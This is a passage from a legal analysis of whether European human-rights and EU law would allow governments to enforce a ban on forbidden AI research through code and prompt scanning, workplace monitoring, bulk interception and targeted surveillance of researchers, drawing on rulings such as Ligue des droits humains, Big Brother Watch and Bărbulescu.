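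A German court would probably ask for less justification for a program that checked one company's code for a few listed techniques, because its method and data would both be narrow. An agency that pooled code, prompts and device logs from every laboratory to look for suspicious patterns would be running something close to the Hessian platform.

Supporters of automation have a fair point that scanning by software can intrude less than reading by people. The Strasbourg court regards the automatic stages of mass interception as less serious than the stage at which analysts read the results. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, a study of British security agencies and police forces, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) list six factors for judging how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy: the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, the management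 of the data, and the time and resources involved. They suggest that officials should consider whether a system that intrudes somewhat at first could reduce intrusion later. They also warn about the cumulative effect of connected systems over a long period. An example would be a code scanner that triggers a search of a developer's messages, which in turn triggers a check of the developer's prompts.

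### What the passenger-data ruling requires

The most detailed European rules on automated screening come from air travel. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the authorities booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Before the passengers arrive or depart, a police unit automatically compares the data with watchlists and preset criteria, such as travel patterns typical of drug couriers. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system.

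In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by reading it so narrowly that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), describes the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance. The Court allowed states to use it against terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel, but not against ordinary crime or for any other purpose.

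The ruling also bars authorities from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the result properly. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work. If a passenger sues, the court must see all the grounds and evidence for the decision, and the passenger must see them too unless state security is at stake.

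It is unclear whether these limits would rule out a large language model that reviews code, and Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the ban debatable. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not rewrite its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the Court's wording. But the Court's reason for the ban still applies, because even the model's makers often cannot explain a particular answer. The model could write an explanation for each alert, but the explanation might not reflect how it reached the result.

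An alert about code would be easier to confirm or refute than an alert about a passenger based on travel data, provided that the law defined the forbidden methods clearly. An expert can read the flagged lines and decide whether they contain a forbidden training method, whereas a travel pattern only hints at what a passenger intends.

The passenger system was also often wrong. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The European Commission's own review reported that the checks flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that officials, after checking the results, passed on only 0.11% of all passengers to other authorities.

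The Court called the number of false matches "fairly substantial" but did not strike the system down for that reason. It held that the system's suitability depends essentially on officials verifying each match properly, under clear rules and objective criteria. An official who approved every alert would not meet that requirement. In December 2023 the Court held, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that an automatically calculated score is itself an automated decision if the banks that receive it rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an alert would itself be an automated decision if an inspectorate opened an investigation after every one.

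### Why most alerts would be wrong

When violators are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are wrong depends on the number of people scanned (N), the number of violators among them (V), the proportion of violators the classifier catches (d) and the proportion of innocent people it wrongly flags (f).

Share of alerts that are wrong = f(N − V) / [f(N − V) + dV]

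Suppose classifiers checked the prompts of ten million people for a year, and 100 of those people were using AI models for forbidden research. If the classifiers caught 95% of the violators and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, they would produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 99% of the alerts would be wrong. The table compares this with scanning only the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies, assuming 20 of them broke the rules. The 5,000 is an estimate by Scher and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

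| | Users' prompts | Technical staff, same accuracy | Technical staff, lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violators | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 5 | about 249 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 99% | 21% | 93% |

Scanning fewer people greatly reduces the share of false alerts if the classifier stays equally accurate. But its accuracy might fall, because much of the permitted work at an AI company looks like the forbidden work. Distinguishing a permitted improvement to an existing model from a forbidden one would be much harder than distinguishing a recipe from a training algorithm. The last column assumes this lower accuracy, and nearly all the alerts are false again.

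The first column probably makes the classifier look better than it would be, because it counts each person once, while software would check each request. If every user sent 1,000 requests a year and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be ten million false alerts, an average of one for each user. For half the alerts about users to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000 over the whole year. Scher also expects some violators to disguise their requests, as people already do to get past AI companies' filters.

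A government could answer that false alarms are quick to clear up, since three full-time staff could deal with all 10,000 in a year if each took half an hour. But the burden would fall mainly on the people flagged, because an official would read their conversations with an AI model, and some might lose access to their accounts in the meantime. A high error rate does not by itself make a system unlawful, since the Court accepted a passenger system in which about 83% of matches were wrong. However, that system screened booking details and wrongly flagged five people for every correct match, while the classifier in the example would screen the content of conversations and wrongly flag about a hundred.

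### Prompts and private messages

The EU has debated a similar plan since 2022, a proposed regulation against child sexual abuse material that opponents call "chat control". The European Commission's proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read.

For now, scanning is voluntary. An exception to the ePrivacy Directive allows messaging providers to search unencrypted messages for child abuse images and for adults grooming children for abuse. The European Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026, as Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) reports, and the exception lapsed on 3 April. The Council adopted a new version on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The new version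 lasts until 3 April 2028 and, at Parliament's insistence, excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

The permanent law remains in dispute. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. They had not agreed whether voluntary scanning should cover new images and grooming as well as known images, or whether a judge must approve it. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants to allow monitoring only of specific targets and with a judge's permission, but the Council and the Commission disagree.

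The protection of encryption then came into question again. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which held the Council presidency, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. On 1 December, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter thought this far from certain.

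Scanning prompts for forbidden research would raise most of the same objections. It would cover very many people with no link to the offence, and it would depend on the kind of detection the negotiators find hardest to accept. Software can find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which rarely gives a false match. Little forbidden research could be matched this way, so a classifier would have to interpret what people write, as classifiers that look for grooming do. Prompts can also be as private as messages, since people ask AI models about illnesses, debts and marriages.

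Prompts also differ from messages, because a messaging company only carries a message between two people, while an AI company's own model has to process a prompt to answer it. The ePrivacy Directive therefore probably does not protect prompts as it protects messages, although the GDPR and the Charter rights to privacy and data protection still protect them. Users might also expect an AI company to check for misuse, since most say in their terms that they do.

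A government might therefore prefer to ask companies to add forbidden research to the uses they already look for, without passing a law. Courts could still review that monitoring. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), the police had encouraged and helped a woman to record telephone calls from a lawyer. The Strasbourg court attributed the recording to the state and found a violation because the recording had no legal basis. According to Reuter, the president of the German Bar Association makes a related point about messages, that indiscriminate mass surveillance does not become lawful because providers carry it out voluntarily.

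*La Quadrature du Net* suggests that a state order to scan all prompts would require at least a serious threat to national security and a time limit. Even that might not be enough, because the French programs in that case did not examine content, and generalised access to content can violate the essence of the right to privacy. The EU Council's lawyers warned of this risk in a 2023 opinion on orders to scan private messages. No court has decided whether the limit on generalised access applies when software examines everything but passes on only alerts.

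A judge-approved order to scan the account of a named suspect would be much easier to defend, and is roughly what Parliament wants for messages. Scher suggests an alternative that would not require anyone to read prompts, in which AI chips would run only approved models that lack the skill to do forbidden research or refuse to do it. Scher admits that methods for making models refuse still fail too often, but courts would compare scanning everyone's prompts with this option, and scanning would become harder to justify as the methods improved.

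### Encrypted prompts after *Podchasov*

In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the communications of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, explaining that it could not decrypt their end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without creating a weakness that would affect every user. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost.

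In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 8. It accepted that the company would have had to weaken encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat, and that criminals could exploit the weakness. The court considered this disproportionate, particularly because the police had other ways to investigate suspects. It also condemned the rest of the Russian law, which made companies store the content of all communications for up to six months and gave the security services direct access to them. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, but the court's interpretation of Article 8 still applies to the 46 remaining members.

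The ruling has little direct effect on most prompts, because the AI company can already read them. It would matter for services that process prompts inside sealed hardware, where even the company running the service cannot see them, and for models that people run on their own computers. Prompt scanning works well only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips, so a state would have to ban sealed services, open them or install a classifier inside them.

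Opening every encrypted service to catch a few researchers would be very close to what Russia demanded. A built-in classifier that reported only alerts would be a harder case. Defenders would argue that it left the encryption intact, while critics would answer that a scanner on everyone's hardware is itself a weakness, because somebody could exploit it or redirect it to other subjects. The Strasbourg court has not ruled on this kind of scanning.

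### Software on work devices

Employees keep their privacy at work, but they can expect less of it than at home. The leading case began at a private company in Bucharest, which had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week. When he denied having used the account privately, it showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use.

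A chamber of the Strasbourg court found no violation, but in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) the Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can rehear important cases, disagreed by eleven votes to six. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts must consider:

- whether the employer told staff clearly and in advance that it might monitor them, and how;
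- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content or only the flow of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated purpose;
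- whether there were adequate safeguards, above all against an employer reading content without prior notice.

The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew in advance that his employer might read the messages themselves, or why it needed to.

Monitoring staff without full prior notice does not always violate their right to privacy. A Spanish supermarket manager noticed that stock worth thousands of euros was disappearing each month, and that the losses were growing. The manager told staff about some new cameras but not about those filming the tills. After ten days of filming, the company dismissed 14 employees. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber found no violation of the right to privacy, by fourteen votes to three. It reasoned that there was a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct by several people acting together, the filming was short and covered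 an area open to customers, and few people saw the recordings. The judges added that the slightest suspicion would not be enough to justify hidden cameras.

German courts are strict about software that records everything. A company told its staff that it would log their internet traffic and the use of its systems, then installed a keylogger, which recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The records showed that a web developer had worked on a private computer game and on tasks for his father's business, and the company dismissed him. In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled that the company could not use the evidence and that the dismissal was invalid. German data-protection law allowed such a program only when facts supported a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty.

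These cases favour narrow, announced monitoring of AI developers. Software that checked whether staff were copying a model's code to an outside server would record little about their lives. A keylogger on every researcher's laptop would capture passwords, unfinished notes and drafts of private messages, and the German ruling suggests that a general fear of forbidden research would not justify it. Recording everything might also undermine Scher's plan to rely on whistleblowers, since an engineer could hardly report a violation from a device that inspectors or the employer monitored. A 2019 EU directive requires those who receive reports to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential.

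### When the state gives the order

Bărbulescu, the Spanish cashiers and the German developer all worked for private companies. In the Bărbulescu and Spanish cases, the Strasbourg court therefore asked whether the national courts had adequately protected the employees from their employers, and it gives states considerable discretion over how to provide that protection. If a state ordered the monitoring, it would itself be interfering with privacy and would have to meet the full test, beginning with a clear legal basis.

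*Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017) illustrates the difference. In 2011 the dean of mathematics at the University of Montenegro had cameras installed in seven lecture halls to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. The recordings were to be kept for 30 days. Two professors complained, and the national data-protection agency ordered the university to remove the cameras. The professors then sued for compensation, but the Montenegrin courts held that a lecture hall is a public place where teachers have no private life.

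The Strasbourg court disagreed by four votes to three. It reasoned that teachers also form relationships with students in lecture halls, so the cameras affected their private life. Because the university was a public body, the court treated the filming as interference by the state, and found that it had no basis in law. National law allowed cameras only if there was no other way to protect people, property or confidential data, and nobody had shown that anything was in danger. The law did not mention monitoring teaching as a purpose. A public university that installed scanning software in its AI laboratory on a dean's instructions could lose in the same way, without the judges weighing the danger from AI.

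A statute ordering the software would solve that problem, and announcing the scheme would satisfy the requirement of notice. Other factors from *Bărbulescu* would weigh more heavily against the state than against an employer. An employee found in breach could face prosecution as well as dismissal. The results would reach outside inspectors, perhaps foreign ones, as well as a few managers. An employee who dislikes a company's monitoring can look for another job in the same field, but a law covering every AI developer would remove that choice, so a signed consent form would carry little weight.

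EU law would usually apply too, because the employer would be processing its staff's data on the state's orders. The GDPR allows an employer to process data to comply with a legal obligation, but the law creating that obligation must be proportionate to a legitimate aim. In effect, a court would examine the statute instead of the employer's reasons.

A law requiring such software would also take some collective influence away from German employees. Under the Works Constitution Act, a works council, which represents a company's staff, has a say in whether and how the employer introduces technology that can monitor them. In practice, it can demand limits on what the software records and who may see the data. But this right applies only to the extent that no statute already settles the matter. If parliament prescribed every detail of the software, it would have to include in the law the limits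 that a works council would otherwise have negotiated.

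## Could intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk to find hidden projects?

Scanning software can check only organisations the authorities already know about. To find hidden projects, Scher relies on whistleblowers and on intelligence agencies, which can intercept communications. The method with the widest reach is bulk interception, in which an agency copies large streams of traffic, usually from the cables that carry it between countries, and then searches the copies.

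In two judgments on 25 May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but ruled against the British and Swedish governments because of particular faults in their laws. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), journalists and human-rights organisations complained that British agencies could intercept their messages, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed American and British surveillance programmes in 2013. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a Swedish foundation that often discussed sensitive matters by email and telephone made a similar complaint.

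### How the intrusion grows

The Court divides bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications, with the data about who sent them, to whom, when and from where, and stores them for a time.
2. Computers apply selectors to the stored material. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, points to a particular person or account. Other searches combine several criteria.
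3. An analyst examines what the computers have picked out.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, for example in a report, and may share them with other agencies or foreign governments.

The judges held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception, including storage. They rejected the British government's argument that meaningful interference happens only when the system selects a message for examination. But they considered the interference fairly minor if the agency discards the material at once, because most of it belongs to people who do not interest the agency. The intrusion grows when a selector singles somebody out, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads the messages or studies a particular person.

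Suppose an engineer in Zurich emails a colleague abroad about a new way to train models. The engineer loses little privacy if a computer copies the email and deletes it seconds later, but much more if the email matches a keyword and goes to an analyst whose report reaches inspectors in another country.

In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand*, Nora Ni Loideain, a lawyer at the University of London, criticises the staged approach. She thinks that treating bulk interception as a single interference that grows by degrees understates the intrusion. Earlier Strasbourg cases treated an agency's access to intercepted data as a separate, further interference, and the Court of Justice of the EU still does this with stored telephone records.

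### What the law must regulate

The judges accepted that terrorists, criminals and hostile states can use technology to communicate undetected, and that nobody can predict which route a message will take across the internet. They also cited Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had seen much secret material and concluded that no combination of targeted interception, informants and commercial cyber-defence products could replace bulk interception. States therefore have wide discretion to decide whether they need such a system, but less in how they run it.

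In a criminal investigation, the law must say which offences justify interception and whose communications the police may intercept. These rules do not suit a search for unknown threats, so the Court does not require suspicion against anyone beforehand. It requires "end-to-end safeguards" instead. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must approve the operation at the outset, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. When judging a national system as a whole, the Court examines whether the law clearly defines eight matters:

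1. the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for approval;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. limits on how long interception and storage may last, and rules on when the agency must destroy the material;
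7. supervision by an independent authority with power to act on breaches;
8. independent review after the event, also with power to act on breaches.

The body that approves the operation must be independent of the government, though it does not have to be a court, and it must know the purpose of the interception and the cables or routes involved.

The British system had three fundamental defects. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the interception. Applications for warrants did not state which categories of selectors the agency would use. Analysts could also use a selector tied to an identifiable person without anyone else in the agency approving it beforehand.

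Parliament had already replaced the law with a 2016 act, under which a minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Ni Loideain doubts that this "double lock" satisfies the judgment. But a court could reasonably decide that a commissioner who can refuse a warrant provides independent approval, as long as the commissioner really examines the case for the warrant.

Sweden already had a special court that issued permits for up to six months, normally after hearing a representative who argued for privacy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Mass surveillance* (2024), the Swedish law still failed because it had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and provided no effective after-the-fact review.

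Review after the event matters particularly to AI researchers, who would rarely learn that an agency had intercepted their messages. Sweden had a duty to notify people whom it had targeted by name, but by 2010 its agency had never done so, citing secrecy. An inspectorate also checked the agency's conduct on request. It handled 132 requests between 2010 and 2017 and found nothing unlawful. In Britain, anybody who suspected interception could complain to a tribunal that saw secret documents and could order the destruction of records. The European Court of Human Rights praised this remedy and said that a remedy that does not depend on notification may even protect people better.

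### Could a law state the grounds precisely?

Swedish law lists eight purposes for which the agency may intercept signals. According to the Swedish judgment, these include tracking the spread of military equipment and weapons of mass destruction, and monitoring foreign intelligence operations against Swedish interests. A legislature could add an equally precise purpose for AI, such as finding foreign projects that breach a named treaty by training models with more than a stated amount of computation. Covert research on algorithms would be harder to define, for the same reasons that restricted research is hard to define in any statute.

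The European Court of Human Rights might not require a new legal ground for these searches. British law allowed bulk interception on grounds of national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it affected national security. The Court called these grounds relatively broad but held that strong safeguards elsewhere can compensate. A government that regarded covert AI projects as a threat to national security could therefore try to search for them under its existing powers. It would still have to describe the material it wanted in specific terms. British ministers issued certificates that allowed analysts to examine, for example, "material providing intelligence on terrorism", and the Court found this too general. A certificate for "intelligence on advanced AI" would have the same fault.

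The Court approved bulk interception as a protection against serious external threats, so the power is better suited to finding a foreign project than a secret laboratory at home. Sweden prohibits interception when sender and recipient are both in the country, and its intelligence agency must destroy such messages once it recognises them. But the old British definition of external communications could include a person in Britain browsing the internet or saving files to the cloud. AI developers do much of their work on rented computers, some of them abroad, so a search for foreign projects could also collect a good deal of domestic research.

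### Which selectors, and who approves them?

An agency's application must at least state the categories of selectors it will use. The Court does not expect it to list every selector, since there may be very many and they may change often. Selectors tied to identifiable people need stricter approval, and those connected to journalists need the strictest. The approval rules in the table come from *Big Brother Watch*, and applying them to AI is an inference.

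| Selector | Whose messages it would catch | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Technical keywords | Anyone discussing how to train AI models, mostly for lawful work | An independent body approves the category |
| Chip trade, such as model numbers and dealers' addresses | Dealers, shippers and ordinary buyers | The same, plus the rule in the next row if an address identifies a person |
| A scientist's email address or telephone number | The scientist and everyone who writes to or calls that person | The agency records why it needs the selector, and somebody else in the agency verifies the reasons beforehand |
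| A journalist's email address or telephone number | The journalist and confidential sources | A judge or another independent body decides beforehand |

Technical keywords look like a poor tool for finding hidden projects because people use the same words for permitted and forbidden research. False matches would greatly outnumber real ones, as in the earlier example of classifiers that scan prompts. Encryption also hides the words of many messages.

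Search terms from the chip trade seem more promising, because someone has to buy or rent chips for a covert project. An agency could look for chip orders placed through newly founded companies, or for dealers who suddenly ship to an unusual address. Many of those messages would concern business more than private life, so the intrusion would be smaller.

An agency could also study records of who contacted whom, rather than the messages themselves. British agencies kept such records for up to several months and assembled small pieces of data into a "jigsaw" to find what the government called "unknown unknowns". This is probably the closest existing practice to a search for a hidden laboratory, which might look, for example, for several specialists who stop publishing and start exchanging messages with the same remote site.

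The judges accepted storage for that long, but held that the published rules must state the period. They were not persuaded that collecting such records intrudes less than collecting content, because in bulk the records can reveal a person's contacts, movements and browsing. They therefore applied the same safeguards to both, although the detailed rules may differ.

Searching for a scientist's name or address would be far more effective, but it would become surveillance of that person. The Court requires the agency to justify each such search term separately. If an AI treaty produced a list of several thousand people who had worked on restricted topics, the agency could hardly use one standard explanation for the whole list. In the British system, analysts chose a reason from a drop-down menu and added some text of their own. An official who inspected the system in 2016 was impressed by the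 quality of these statements. The judges still found the system inadequate because nobody checked the statements in advance.

### Would researchers get the protection that journalists have?

A judge or another independent body must give approval before an agency uses a selector connected to a journalist or runs a search that is very likely to turn up confidential journalistic material. That body must find that an "overriding requirement in the public interest" justifies the search and consider whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. If an analyst comes across such material by accident, the agency needs independent permission to keep examining it. British law did not require any of this, so the Court also found a violation of the right to freedom of expression.

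The Court protects journalists in this way because sources who fear exposure will stop talking to them, and the public will then learn less about matters that concern it. Most messages between AI engineers involve no such source. A discussion of a faulty training run is confidential in the same way as much business correspondence. An agency looking for hidden AI projects would also be looking for researchers, so requiring an overriding public interest for each one would largely defeat the search.

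The argument is stronger for researchers who investigate AI companies or governments and receive leaked documents. In a 2016 case about access to official information, the Strasbourg court said that academic researchers also have a high level of protection for work on matters of public concern. Article 19, a free-speech organisation, asked the judges in *Big Brother Watch* to give non-governmental organisations the same protection as journalists. The judges did not have to decide this, because the organisations that had complained about free expression had not first used the remedies available in Britain.

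A legislature could go further than the Court requires. Swedish law requires the agency to destroy, with exceptions, messages that identify anonymous media sources, communications between suspects and their lawyers, and confidences given in confession or religious counselling. A law on AI searches could add to this list reports from whistleblowers, on whom Scher's plan also depends.

### The German limits

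Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals challenged the German Federal Intelligence Service's monitoring of foreigners' communications abroad. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that basic rights bind German authorities outside Germany too. The secrecy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press therefore protect foreigners in other countries. People keep this protection even when they work for a foreign organisation, so an engineer at an AI company in California could in principle invoke it against German interception.

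The court accepted such surveillance but called it an "exceptional power" because the service needs no specific ground for suspicion. Only an agency that collects foreign intelligence and cannot act on it directly, for instance by making arrests, may hold this power. A German AI inspectorate with power to raid laboratories therefore could not hold it. Among other things, the law must specify the purposes of surveillance, require the service to filter out the communications of Germans and people in Germany, limit the storage of traffic data and protect confidential relationships.

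The main difficulty in searching for AI projects would be sharing the results. The service may report to the federal government for political information without meeting any particular threshold. It may give other bodies personal data only to protect especially weighty interests, and only if there are signs of an identifiable danger or sufficiently specific grounds to suspect a crime. It could therefore tell the chancellor that a foreign state was probably running a secret AI project, but could not give an inspectorate the names of two engineers merely because of their contacts.

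The ruling also covers selectors supplied by allies. If the service used American search terms and automatically sent back the matches, it would have to check both the terms and the matches thoroughly. A court-like body must be able to make final decisions on the key steps, and a separate body must do random checks. This is stricter than the Strasbourg rule, which lets the agency itself approve a selector tied to a person.

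The same court's order of October 2024 accepted searches for signs of cyberattacks in principle. A government could also cite it to show that a technical danger can justify a search even when one party to the communication is in Germany. But a cyberattack can leave malicious code in the traffic, and a program can recognise that code without interpreting what people say. A covert AI project may leave no such trace, in which case the service would have to search for words, purchases or people. A court would probably consider that more intrusive.

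### Procedure or proportionality?

The Court of Justice of the EU is stricter than the Strasbourg court about how much data agencies may obtain. Under *Privacy International*, a state may not make companies send everybody's traffic and location data to its agencies, whereas the Strasbourg court lets agencies collect such data in bulk, along with the content of messages, if the safeguards are good enough. Norway's government urged the Strasbourg court not to adopt the Court of Justice's criteria, in particular the test of strict necessity.

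EU law generally does not apply when a state taps a cable by its own means, so the legality of a search for AI projects could depend on whether the state or a telecoms company connects the cable. Sweden requires telecoms companies to bring cross-border signals to agreed transfer points, where its intelligence agency can access them. Under the reasoning in *Privacy International*, that duty could bring the Swedish system under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, where it would be much harder to defend. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the Swedish system.

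Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the Strasbourg court has in effect stopped testing whether mass surveillance is proportionate. They say a proper review would go through every step of the test, from whether the measure violates the essence of privacy to whether its proven benefit outweighs its harm. In their view, the eight matters the court examines address only whether surveillance is in accordance with the law, and the judges take the government's word on necessity and benefit. They conclude that procedural requirements have become "a substitute rather than a complement" for the proportionality test.

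They also doubt the benefit of bulk interception. A 2015 British report described six successes, but they find that in at least four of them, and possibly all six, the agencies already had a suspicion and used the intercepted data to support it. They also cite SURVEILLE, a research project that Scheinin led, which rated mass surveillance as only moderately useful for detecting threats and extremely intrusive. They argue that terrorists are so rare that searching everybody's communications cannot reliably find them. Covert AI projects are presumably even rarer.

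Critics also suspect a double standard. The Court trusted Britain and Sweden, but in *Podchasov* it held that Russia's generalised access to the content of messages, without sufficient safeguards, impaired the very essence of privacy. Critics welcome that finding and hope the Court will apply it to western European states. The Court could refuse if it considers those states' safeguards sufficient.

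The best defence of the Court is that it cannot measure the benefit of secret operations. Agencies cannot publish their successes without revealing their methods, and an international court that sees only part of the evidence would be guessing. An independent national body that can see the files can assess whether each warrant is necessary and proportionate. The Court requires states to have such bodies, and both governments lost because their safeguards were inadequate. Some scholars cited by Duroy and Scheinin consider this a sensible division of work between Strasbourg and national authorities.

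This defence is fairly strong, and the criticism goes too far in places. Duroy and Scheinin write that whether a state's practice follows its rules hardly matters to the outcome, but the judges looked at practice in some detail. They noted, for example, that British inspectors had examined 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. The judges also had more than the government's word about the benefit, since the reviewer who found bulk interception indispensable was independent and had seen secret evidence. But they did not themselves weigh that benefit against the loss of privacy, and the public cannot check the reviewer's conclusion.

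A government would first need an independent review of whether bulk interception can find covert AI projects, and whether tracking chips and money and using informants would work as well. Without that review, the Strasbourg court might still accept the government's judgment, as long as the law regulated all eight matters. But the court's approach would then be much harder to defend, because nobody outside the government would have assessed the benefit.

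## Could individual researchers be tracked, questioned or infiltrated?

Under the Convention, an agency does not need to suspect anyone to search cable traffic for an unknown project. Stricter rules apply once it targets a particular engineer by tapping their phone, placing an agent on their team or tracking their journeys. The rulings on these methods concern terrorists, political activists and ordinary criminals, so applying them to AI researchers is an inference.

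### Who can challenge secret surveillance?

The Strasbourg court normally hears only people who can show that a measure has affected them, and people under secret surveillance can rarely show that. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones, in some cases without ever telling the people concerned. The Court heard the complaint because secrecy would otherwise have put the surveillance beyond challenge. It reasoned that the "menace of surveillance" restricts communication for everyone who uses the post or the telephone. The lawyers lost because the Court found the German safeguards adequate.

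Later rulings diverged on how much an applicant had to show. The Court settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), brought by the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, who challenged a requirement that Russian mobile networks install equipment giving the security services direct access to everybody's calls. The Court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because it targets a group the applicant belongs to or because it covers all users of a service. It then examines the remedies in the applicant's own country. If these are effective, the applicant must also show that their own situation puts them at potential risk of surveillance. Otherwise, they need not show any personal risk.

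If a law allowed secret monitoring of people who had worked on restricted research, all of those people would meet the first condition. Even in a country with good remedies, a former research leader at a large AI company could probably show that they were personally at risk of being monitored. Individual AI researchers can challenge a law more easily when it targets them more narrowly.

### What the law must require before an agency watches someone

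The judges found that Russian law lacked adequate safeguards and violated the right to privacy. Their reasons can be used as a checklist for any statute on targeted surveillance.

| Safeguard | What the Court requires | Fault in the Russian law |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Enough detail on the offences or dangers that allow surveillance | Officials could decide almost freely what endangered "ecological" or "economic" security |
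| People | Defined categories | It included anyone who "may have information" about an offence, without further explanation |
| Duration | Rules on expiry, renewal and stopping | Outside criminal cases, no duty to stop when surveillance was no longer necessary |
| Data | Immediate destruction of irrelevant material | Agencies could keep it for six months |
| Approval | An independent body checks the evidence, and the warrant names a person or a single set of premises | Some warrants covered every call in an area |
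| Supervision | Independent checks on what agencies actually do | The equipment kept no log of interceptions |
| Remedy | Notification afterwards, or a court open to anyone who suspects surveillance | People learned of it only through a prosecution or a leak |

Russia required a judge's approval, but the judges rarely checked anything. One district court said it never refused a request, and in 2013 Russian courts granted 416,045 of the 420,242 requests made under the main surveillance statute. The Strasbourg court requires whoever approves surveillance to verify a "reasonable suspicion", meaning facts that indicate the person is planning, committing or has committed a crime, or another act that the law makes a ground for surveillance. They must also ask whether a less intrusive method would work.

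Scher proposes gathering intelligence on known high-risk researchers, meaning those relatively likely to carry out important forbidden research, for instance because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the expertise. The proposal faces a serious obstacle because these criteria only describe what people are able to do. A judge would need some evidence that they are doing it, such as a payment for chips through an unconnected company or an informant's account of a secret team.

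The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that police may sometimes tap the phone of someone who is not a suspect but may know about an offence. A statute could therefore cover a chip dealer who had supplied a suspected project, if it clearly defined this category of people. The Court has also accepted a Bulgarian procedure for urgent surveillance without a judge's prior approval. It faulted Russia's procedure, which allowed such surveillance for up to 48 hours, because the law did not limit its use in national security cases to immediate and serious danger.

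### Agents inside organisations

Bulgaria's State Agency for National Security may place its officers in jobs at other organisations. These "agents on cover" work under their real names, make no recordings and hide only their connection with the agency, unlike "agents under cover", who may use false identities and recording devices. Until 2018 the organisation had to agree to the placement. The agency complained that some managers would not cooperate, so the government dropped the requirement and extended the power to associations and to professionals such as accountants and journalists. It exempted lawyers in private practice after the bar protested.

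Green Alliance, an environmental association, suspected that an undercover agent had infiltrated it but could not find out. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed its challenge in 2021, holding that an undercover agent could not affect anybody's private life, home or correspondence.

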